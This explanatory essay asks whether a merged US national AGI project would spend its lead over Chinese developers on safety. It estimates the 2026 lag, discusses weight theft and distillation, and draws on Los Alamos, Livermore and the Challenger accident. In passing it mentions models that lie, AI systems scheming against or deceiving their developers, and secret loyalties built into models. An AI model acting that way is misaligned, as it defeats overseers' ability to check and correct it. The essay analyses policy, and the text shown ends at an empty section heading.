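# Whether a Consolidated National AGI Project Would Spend Its Lead on Safety

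## The claim and the four premises it needs

A national AGI project would merge a country's leading AI laboratories under government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. In the United States, these laboratories belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, which compete for customers, researchers and capital. Some supporters of a merger argue that ending this domestic race would let the country slow down and make its systems safe before relying on them. Critics doubt that a government with such an advantage would use it that way.

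The danger supporters have in mind comes from superintelligence, AI that goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress might accelerate until years of advances happen in months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend, might not keep up. Supporters therefore care about time and which developers have it to spare. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If Chinese developers would need nine months to build a model as good as today's best American one, the American lead is nine months.

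### Where the proposal comes from

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for far tighter security at the laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wider public in 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Project*, forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks this could happen without outright seizure, through a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps by way of a joint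 venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, not normative, though in the same essay he ends up calling the project the only sane option. His most insistent argument is about espionage. He believes that no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and that this alone would justify a government project. He also does not want chief executives in sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. His safety argument is that competition could push every laboratory to race through the intelligence explosion. The country may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, he writes, and separate laboratories could do that only by coordinating. A companion essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes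 this as a delay of perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large fraction of computing power from capability work to alignment. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but that with only two months the United States would almost certainly race.

In one passage of *The Project*, he imagines officials looking at ambiguous alignment results and weighing a three-month delay to the next training run, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He asks what they should do, which is the hardest part of the problem, but gives no answer. He isn't confident that a government would handle such a choice competently, but he argues that startups would handle it worse.

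The version that reached Congress had no safety component. All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners asked for multiyear contracting authority, funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give a supply order. They did not ask the companies to merge, so several rival contractors could carry out the program as written. They also defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

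Security remained the most common argument in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Other writers accepted a national program but disliked the wartime model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed a public, civilian-led program similar to Apollo instead. They argued that a secret military project would concentrate power and contribute to a race with China that the United States might lose. Their program would fund safety research, in part because serious accidents would make the public lose trust in AI, but it has no provision for slowing down.

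### Calls for and against nationalization in 2026

By 2026 nationalization had become an ordinary political topic. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported in March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Futurism also quoted him as finding the prospect unlikely "on the current trajectory". In June Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, had warned that the people who wanted to nationalize the laboratories had the momentum.

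Most of those people had aims other than gaining time for safety. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of the major AI companies and hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) urged going further. Both aimed to share the wealth. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026; this is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator) argues that if investors lose faith in the two companies, the government should take them over, run their research as national laboratories and manage their computing like a public utility. Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to end what they call the "dueling training runs" of competing firms, but the benefits they cite are saving money and reducing environmental harm. They regard AGI as a fanciful and antisocial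 goal, so an agency on their plan would not be racing to build it and would have no lead to spend on safety.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) puts more emphasis on danger. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who estimates a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. This argument is about who should hold the technology, and a different owner could still build it just as fast. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links ownership to pace more directly. It describes some form of nationalization as appealing because misaligned AI could result from a political failure to coordinate the arms race.

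Adam Thierer rejected all of these proposals in June, before the latest of them had appeared. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He predicts less innovation, more cronyism, a weaker position against foreign competitors and political control over what AI systems may say. Two of these predictions matter for safety even to readers who don't share his faith in markets. If government control made American AI stagnate, it would slow capability work without producing any alignment research, and the country would lose its lead without having used it for safety. And officials who gain control of a company may use it for purposes nobody mentioned at first. Thierer's example is the Trump administration's special stake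 in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, which it used to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. His longer historical cases, airlines and broadcasting, are weaker guides, since neither industry faced a foreign race or a technology that its own makers thought might kill everyone.

### The argument

The safety case for a merger, then, is one strand among several, and its supporters seldom write it out in full. It needs four premises:

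1. Merging the leading laboratories ends the race among them.
2. The merged project keeps a usable lead over its foreign rivals.
3. Developers can turn extra time into safety.
4. Those in command choose to slow down and use the time that way.

If all four premises hold, a merged project would spend its lead on safety, and superhuman systems would be safer than if the laboratories had kept competing.

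Suppose a merged American project is twelve months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. It stops training more capable models for eight months while its researchers test and repair the one they have. The rival keeps working at its old pace, so the project resumes training with a four-month lead and eight months of safety work done.

The claim fails if any one of the four premises is false. If one American laboratory had stayed outside the merger and was only a month behind, it would pass the paused project early in the second month, and everyone involved would know this before the pause began. If the foreign rival worked 50 percent faster, it would cover twelve months of progress in eight and catch up on the day the pause ended. If it stole the weights, it could catch up at once. If the researchers had no way to tell whether a system more capable than themselves was deceiving them, they could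 end the eight months knowing little more than when they started. If the president ordered the next training run in week three, there would be almost no pause.

Moderate confidence in every step therefore gives rather little confidence in the conclusion. If the first premise is 80 percent likely, and each later one is 80 percent likely given those before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 70 percent each, it is about 24 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the premises depend on one another. A long lead makes restraint easier, which is why Aschenbrenner cares so much about its length. But a project that politicians had presented to the public as the way to beat China might find it harder to stop, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

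If any of the premises is false, so is the claim that consolidation would gain time and that the time would go to safety. A government might still want to merge the laboratories to keep out spies, put elected officials in charge or share the profits, and a merged project might do somewhat more safety work without ever slowing down.

### Spending a lead and exploiting it

A government with a lead can spend it or exploit it. Spending the lead means slowing capability work and using the time for safety, which lets the rival draw closer. Moving computing power from capability work to alignment also counts, because it narrows the gap in the same way. Exploiting the lead means using superior systems for military, intelligence or economic gain, or to get further ahead.

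Aschenbrenner argues both for spending the lead on safety and for preserving it, sometimes within a few pages. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in which he proposes to "cash in" part of the lead for safety, also compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks the advantage from superintelligence might let its holder destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. Anyone who believes this has a powerful reason to slow down for safety and an equally powerful reason not to let the advantage shrink. When Aschenbrenner describes the job of whoever runs the project, he lists first "to build AGI, and to build it fast".

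The two uses can overlap. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its superiority to enforce a nonproliferation regime, under which other countries would give up their superintelligence projects. This is exploitation because it turns capability into power over rivals, but if it worked, it would also give the leader more time. It would still be an open question whether the leader would use that time for safety.

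Slowing development also differs from restricting access to a finished model. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as a precedent for state control over releases, and it may well be one. But the model already existed, and a developer that withholds a model can immediately start training a stronger one. A government can also exploit a model that the public can't use. According to reports in June, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A government that holds back a release has therefore shown caution about who uses a model, which is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than a delayed training run would be.

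### What evidence there is

No merged American project exists as of December 2026. In June, The Cairo Review judged the United States "not close to formal nationalization", but it saw a softer kind already under way, with private laboratories coming to resemble regulated strategic infrastructure. Events that autumn fit that description. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*, reported that the laboratories had joined the consortium, a federal research collaboration, as separate contributors to a $2.4 billion pool of AI tools and computing credits. Less than two weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the leading companies as building a national structure to govern themselves.

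Nobody can therefore observe how a national project treats its lead, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of races, which show how a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead and on how much it fears a rival's victory. In simulated crises, people play the officials who would decide, but they face no real consequences if they decide badly. Technical research gives some idea of what alignment teams could do with additional months. The US government's dealings with frontier models (the most capable of their time) in 2026 show how actual officials behave, although the models belonged to private companies. There are also historical cases of states that held a technological lead and had to choose what to do with it, above all Britain after it launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906 and the United States during its nuclear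 monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

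## What a lead is and how large the American one is

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Estimates published within days put the American lead at anywhere from zero to about six months, partly because people disagreed about how good the model was and partly because they were measuring different things. The second premise depends on a lead that a project could use up in a pause, which most published figures don't measure.

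### Four ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure of the lead is the difference in test scores. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. But a score gap can't be converted into a lead in time, and it shrinks on any test where both models score near the maximum. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6 points on graduate-level science questions and by 34 on a private programming test.

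Most estimates in months measure a past lag by comparing release dates. The analyst takes the rival's newest model, finds the leader's earlier model of the same quality, and counts the months between the two releases.

Release dates also don't account for models that laboratories have yet to release. In a forum comment from spring 2026 that begins *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one user put the gap at less than two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, narrowly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on one independent index. Another user replied that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. Chinese developers may be holding models back as well, which outsiders would have trouble discovering.

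A pause uses up a fourth quantity, the lead as defined earlier, which is the time the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some scale of capability and has been improving by *a* points a month, while the rival will improve by *b* points a month. The lag is then roughly G/*a* and the lead is G/*b*. They are equal only if the rival's future pace matches the leader's past pace.

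In an intelligence explosion, a lead could grow greatly in capability while staying the same in time. Suppose both sides have been gaining 14 points a year and the leader is seven points, or six months, ahead. The leader's AI systems then take over its research, and it gains 42 points in three months while the rival gains 3.5. The rival is now where the leader was six months ago, so the lag is still six months. But the gap has grown to 45.5 points, which would take the rival more than three years to close at its old pace. If the rival's research speeds up in the same way once its models reach the same level, closing that gap will take only six months. Pausing in the middle of an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner proposes, might therefore be easy or very hard to do without losing the lead, and we can't tell which from today's release dates.

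### The estimates of 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model, found the most recent record-setting American model it matched or beat, and counted the time since that American model's release. Epoch treated scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

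CAISI borrows its method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task such that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model therefore has a 50 percent chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and V4 Pro did badly on the two whose questions developers could hardly have trained on. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall,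 a lag of six months, and one from February in hacking skills, a lag of four months.

The British government's AI Security Institute got results similar to CAISI's, which might otherwise be suspect because CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI. NDTV reported that the British institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

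Kimi K3 prompted the lowest estimates of the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest American models at hacking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall and at least four. He added that more progress now fits into each month.

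The gap may have widened again since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. The forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that some Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. An OpenAI model passed 160 in April 2026, so a Chinese model that only just met that deadline would be more than ten months behind it.

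The lag between public models in 2026 was therefore probably four to nine months, and six is a fair single guess. Counting unreleased models would probably add some months. The measured gap is much closer to the two-month lead with which Aschenbrenner expected the country to race than to the two years he thought sufficient. It would leave little or no margin for the eight-month pause in the earlier example.

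### From index points to months

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in scores can be roughly converted into time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which held the record when Kimi K3 appeared, scored 162.48, compared with 157.33 for Kimi K3.

162.48 − 157.33 = 5.15 points

5.15 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.4 months

Neither score is exact. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the one for Fable 5 from 159.3 to 165.8. If Kimi K3's true score were at the top of its interval and Fable 5's at the bottom, there would be no gap. If the reverse were true, the gap would be more than nine months. Neither extreme is likely.

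The measured lag also depends on where an analyst starts counting, because models come out in jumps. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the count can start from the leader's next better model, from its next worse one, or from a smooth line through all of them. For Kimi K3, the next better record holder dates from March 5, 2026, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. The next worse one dates from February 5, which gives 5.3 months, and Epoch's trend line gives 5.1. These three results agree fairly well, but the methods don't always. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were eight points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, that gap should equal a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was four.

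The conversion also uses the American rate of progress, but the length of the lead depends on the Chinese rate. From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, the 5.15-point gap would be a lead of a little over five months. From January to July 2026, the score rose at a rate of nearly 20 points a year, which would make the lead about three months.

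Index scores matter only as a guide to what models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes giving six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. If a national project cared mainly about automating research or finding software flaws, its lead in that skill could be much longer or shorter than the general figure.

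### What shortens a lead

A rival can catch up without repeating all the leader's work. The quickest way is to steal the model's weights, which lets the rival match the leader as soon as it has enough chips to run them. Stealing research secrets, such as a better training method, spares it the months of failed experiments that the discovery took. It can also learn these ideas from what the leader publishes, or by hiring someone who knows them, such as a researcher the leader has fired or lost.

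Distillation is slower than theft but much easier. A developer sends a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and, in a passage quoted in againstmoloch's *AI Radar #31*, describes GLM-5.2 as distilled from Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits than on general tests. This is plausible, because a student model learns little about tasks that its teacher refuses to perform.

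Distillation affects how long a pause could last in two ways. First, it works best up to the teacher's level, so a rival that depends on it would slow down as it caught up and had to make its own advances. Second, it requires access to the teacher's outputs. If a merged project stopped selling access to its models during a pause, rivals would lose the outputs they train on, and Chinese progress might fall below its 2026 pace. If the project kept selling access to fund itself, it would help its rivals close the gap.

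### Laboratory security and the discount for theft

Jeremie and Edouard Harris investigated the laboratories from 2022 to early 2024 and recount what they heard in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Researchers at one laboratory joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. By April 2025, after a second round of interviews with more than 100 specialists, the Harrises found that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat, but still thought it almost certain that Chinese intelligence had penetrated every one of them. They concluded that until this changed, "there is no lead for us to lose".

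This conclusion goes too far. If China could steal and use whatever it wanted, its companies would have little reason to release models six months behind. The lag suggests that thieves have missed the most valuable material, or that China lacks the chips to exploit it. A government could also be keeping a stolen model for its own use, which no benchmark would reveal. The evidence from 2026 is thinner and mostly concerns access to finished models: the distillation of Claude, suspected Chinese access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and reports that OpenAI and Google had sold services to blacklisted Chinese groups. It does not show that the laboratories can now keep out a determined state.

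A project that plans a pause should therefore discount its lead for the risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a fixed chance *h* of stealing the model weights each month, and a theft ends the lead at once. The chance that the weights are still safe after *k* months is (1 − *h*)^*k*, and summing this over every month of the lead gives the time the project can expect to have.

| Monthly chance of theft | Expected time from a 6-month lead | Chance it lasts all 6 months | Expected time from a 12-month lead | Chance it lasts all 12 months |
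|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 months | 89% | 10.5 months | 78% |
| 5% | 5.0 months | 74% | 8.7 months | 54% |
| 10% | 4.2 months | 53% | 6.5 months | 28% |

Nobody knows the true monthly chance, so these rows are only illustrations, but they show that better security can be worth more than a longer lead. A project with a 12-month lead and a 10 percent monthly risk can expect 6.5 months of lead. Cutting the risk to 2 percent would add four months, about the size of the whole American lead over Kimi K3.

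The averages also don't show whether a project would know that its weights had been stolen, and a skilled thief leaves no trace. A project that lost its weights in the second month might keep pausing until the sixth, believing it was still ahead. Keeping the model from the public would not prevent this, because thieves can also steal the weights of a model that its developer uses only internally, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out.

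### How observers misread DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many people concluded that the American lead was gone.

Public scores gave their view some support. R1 came within three points of OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index, a gap of about two and a half months at the usual rate of progress. But OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, in December 2024. The version it released in April 2025 scored 7.3 points more than R1, or about six months' progress. If the December version was nearly as good, the real gap in January was more than twice the gap between the public models. No Chinese model scored higher than o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January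 2026, a year after R1. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models during 2025 and also found them behind the best American ones.

The alarm had some basis. By Epoch's count, the lag had fallen from 14 months in May 2024 to about four when R1 appeared, so anyone who had written off the Chinese laboratories was also badly wrong. People noticed a real change and exaggerated it, and they did much the same with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Axios headline about an erased lead and Ahmed's headline about a gap of up to nine months appeared only 19 weeks apart.

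Officials with secret intelligence might judge the lead better than investors, although the United States overestimated German progress on the atomic bomb and underestimated Soviet progress. If the leaders of a national project had believed in January 2025 that China had caught up, they would have thought they had no time to spend on safety, when they probably had six months or more. If they overestimated their lead, they could pause for too long and learn of the mistake only when the rival released a better model.

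## Whether merging the labs ends the domestic race

Suppose three American labs have models of about equal quality, and each expects to release a better one in two months. If one of them stops for three months to study a worrying test result, its customers can switch to a rival's newer model, its investors can move their money, and its researchers can leave for labs that are still doing frontier work. Its managers may think a pause is right and still decide against it because the lab would lose too much. The three could agree to slow down together, but each would have to trust the others to keep their word.

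After a merger, most of the researchers and any customers who wanted the best American model would have nowhere else to go. The project might not lose revenue. When Davidson and Hadshar posted their analysis of a single Western project on a forum, one reader pointed out that competition now pushes prices down toward the cost of running the models, while a project with no close rival could charge far more. One of the two replied that such a project could earn this revenue from weaker models and keep its best ones to itself. Another reader thought it would be easier for a single project to stop and investigate if its researchers saw early signs of scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers).

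This is a strong case if the merger is complete and stays complete. Researchers who disliked the project could leave and start a company, and investors would have good reason to fund the only private alternative. The government would therefore also have to keep new developers out. Davidson and Hadshar assume as much, since they define centralizing as merging every existing project or closing all but the leader, so that only one does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

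### How much racing a merger would remove

Davidson and Hadshar accept that a merger would reduce racing among American developers, but they doubt the reduction would be large, because teams inside the project might race each other. They don't say how, but two groups might each rush to show results first if they expected that to win them the chips for the next training run.

Davidson and Hadshar also compare the merger with regulated competition, which is a fairer test than comparing it with unregulated competition. A regulator might require approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. If it withheld approval from every firm, none would fall behind by waiting. A reader objected that such heavy regulation amounts to centralization, and Davidson answered that one project with sole control of the technology is very different. The reader's point matters more for the first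 premise, though, because a race stops when one authority can halt every training run, and a government can have that power without owning a lab. Davidson and Hadshar think such regulation is feasible, but they list its failure among the ways they could be wrong.

They also argue that competition can produce a race to the top, in which developers try to outdo each other on safety. Competitors have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would end both this race and the race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because the others might.

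The evidence for a race to the top was thin when they wrote, and it later weakened. One reader replied that there had been none in the previous year, when companies had shared little safety research that was useful in products and some leading developers had no safety policy for dangerous capabilities. When the discussion resumed in 2025, a reader observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. Buyers can also reward only the safety they can see, and a model that was deceiving its developers might behave well in everyday use. Davidson agreed that the news weakened the case for relying on consumer pressure, but it changed his overall view only a little because he didn't expect a government project to do much better by default. Other conversations had made him more worried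 about racing, though he still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. On that view, merging some of the labs would help, but merging the last two would do harm.

### Concentrated power and the replies

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing is probably harmful, for reasons that have little to do with racing. It argues that a single project would remove the outside experts best able to expose wrongdoing, give everyone else less access to advanced AI, and tie the project more closely to the government. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps by building secret loyalties into the models. Designers could add checks and balances, but these would exist only as policy. A project with enormous power might ignore them, and they would be easier to abolish than competitors.

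This argument could be right even if the first premise is true, since a project might stop racing and still be dangerous. But it is relevant to whether the project would use its time well. If its leaders falsely claimed to have spent a pause on safety, few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

Several readers thought the paper had weighed the risks wrongly. One noted that its conclusion depends on thinking an AI takeover unlikely. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, but someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept the paper's whole argument about power and still want a merger. Another reader argued that a single project would be more secure. If thieves had a one in three chance of robbing each of three laboratories, they would have about a 70 percent chance of robbing at least one, compared with perhaps 50 percent for a single project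 that attracted all their attention. One author replied that the government could probably protect between two and five projects well enough.

The most original reply would hold even if nobody raced. It compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* projects causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 23 percent for five projects. But the number of draws depends on how many dangerous systems get built, whoever owns them. A merged project that trained five generations in quick succession, with the same risk each time, would draw as many times as five companies that trained one each. If the companies used similar methods, their failures would also tend to coincide, so the chance of at least one disaster would be lower than the formula gives.

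Hadshar replied that more projects mean more attempts at alignment. Davidson added that one responsible laboratory might save the rest by finding a method that works, or by producing strong evidence that ordinary training leads to scheming. He thought this benefit would probably outweigh the danger from one reckless laboratory for the next few years, but said the balance could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

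Some readers expected a merger to slow AI down by making the work more bureaucratic, and one thought this the most important consideration. That reader cited fusion energy, where many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding concentrated on one large type of reactor and progress became very slow. Another reader disputed this history and blamed the materials available at the time. Even if the first reader's account is accurate, bureaucracy slows safety research as well as capability work, so such a delay would be a poor substitute for a deliberate pause.

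### Los Alamos and Livermore

The US government owned the whole nuclear weapons enterprise and set up a rivalry inside it. Los Alamos was the only American laboratory designing nuclear explosives until 1952, when a second opened in Livermore, California, to compete with it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) attributes this partly to a belief that competition improves scientific work, and partly to a complaint from the physicist Edward Teller and others that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. A merged AI project that paused for safety might also draw complaints that it was moving too slowly, and the government might again respond by creating a competitor.

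Los Alamos and Livermore had no shareholders or consumers, but they competed for weapons contracts and standing, and held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. Bartman (2023) recounts in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead for a submarine missile, at less than a tenth the size of any such weapon yet developed. The Navy deployed the warhead in 1960. Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* reports that Bruce Goodwin, who later ran Livermore's weapons program, called this a "name that tune" moment, after the game show in which contestants bid to recognize a song from fewer and fewer notes.

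Los Alamos also felt pressure to compete. In an interview in Los Alamos Science (1983), a former head of its weapons work recalled that when Harold Agnew became director, he wanted to regain the initiative the laboratory had lost to Livermore. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked that the Soviets were "the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy". *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis on the two laboratories, traces their strategies to three incentives from government: military demand, congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

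The rivalry also improved safety. The National Academies credit design competition with advances such as a high explosive that is hard to set off by accident. In 2006 the two laboratories were competing to design a warhead less vulnerable to accidental detonation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*. Los Alamos also showed that an x-ray laser Livermore had been working on was infeasible, and Teller himself said the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest". These accounts come largely from people who admire the system (Bartman is a communications specialist writing for Los Alamos), but the x-ray laser is a clear case of a rival catching an error.

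A race to the top can happen under a single owner if the owner asks for safety and can recognize it. Until 1992, American nuclear weapon designers could determine definitively whether a weapon worked by testing it. AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a system more capable than themselves is deceiving them, so a government holding a competition for the safest model might reward the one that merely looked safest.

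A merged project could contain similar rivals from its first day, because the laboratories would bring their own teams, methods and loyalties. Putting them all on one site might not prevent this, since the Manhattan Project pursued two bomb designs in parallel within Los Alamos.

### Challenger

NASA had no domestic competitor of this kind when it launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. President Reagan had made the Shuttle the country's primary launch system in 1982, and NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained NASA's capabilities, and NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986.

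Having only one launcher made the pressure worse. In its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the Shuttle for "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". Everyone with a satellite to launch was waiting for the same few vehicles. If the government closed or absorbed every other American developer, every agency and company that wanted a more capable model would also be waiting for a single project.

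Budget cuts and a reluctance to turn down missions added to the strain. In 1985 a cut of $83.3 million to a logistics budget of $285.3 million forced NASA to put off buying spare parts, and before Challenger's last flight technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. The shortage did not cause the accident, but it shows that NASA was trying to fly more often than it could afford. The commission also described a "can-do" attitude that made it hard for NASA to refuse an exciting mission. In 1984 NASA designed and flew a rescue of two stranded satellites within ten months. The rescue was a great success, but it used up people and equipment that the regular flights needed.

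On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the rubber seals in the joints reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew for half an hour to discuss it. One of them told the vice president for engineering to put on his "management hat", and they came back in favor of launching. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". NASA's booster manager had already waived a safety restriction on the seals for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the restriction.

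The commission questioned everyone involved about rumors that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, and found no sign of it. NASA had been working under the schedule for years, so the schedule had its effect without White House intervention.

Investigators disagreed about how much schedule pressure contributed to the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission said that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns" but put more weight on poor communication. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the drive for 24 flights had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and admitted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. But the committee thought the fundamental problem was several years of bad technical judgment by managers who had ample information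 about the joints. If so, some of them might have launched even without a deadline. NASA later blamed a combination of complacency, isolated management and schedule pressure, which seems the most plausible explanation.

NASA also faced commercial pressure. It carried satellites for paying customers, and the House committee noted that the government had wanted "internationally competitive flight costs". A merged AI project that sold access to its models would face similar pressure. So would a more restricted project that Davidson and Hadshar suggest, which would do only pre-training and safety testing while private companies adapted and sold its models. That restriction would limit the project's power, but the companies would all want the next model soon.

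The response to the accident supports merging. NASA stopped flying and moved the next launch beyond June 1987, and the House committee praised this decision for removing unnecessary pressure. Such a long halt would have been much harder for a private company with a competitor ready to take its customers. A single project can stop for a year or more once its owner agrees, although in this case the owner agreed only after seven people had died.

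### Who sets the deadlines

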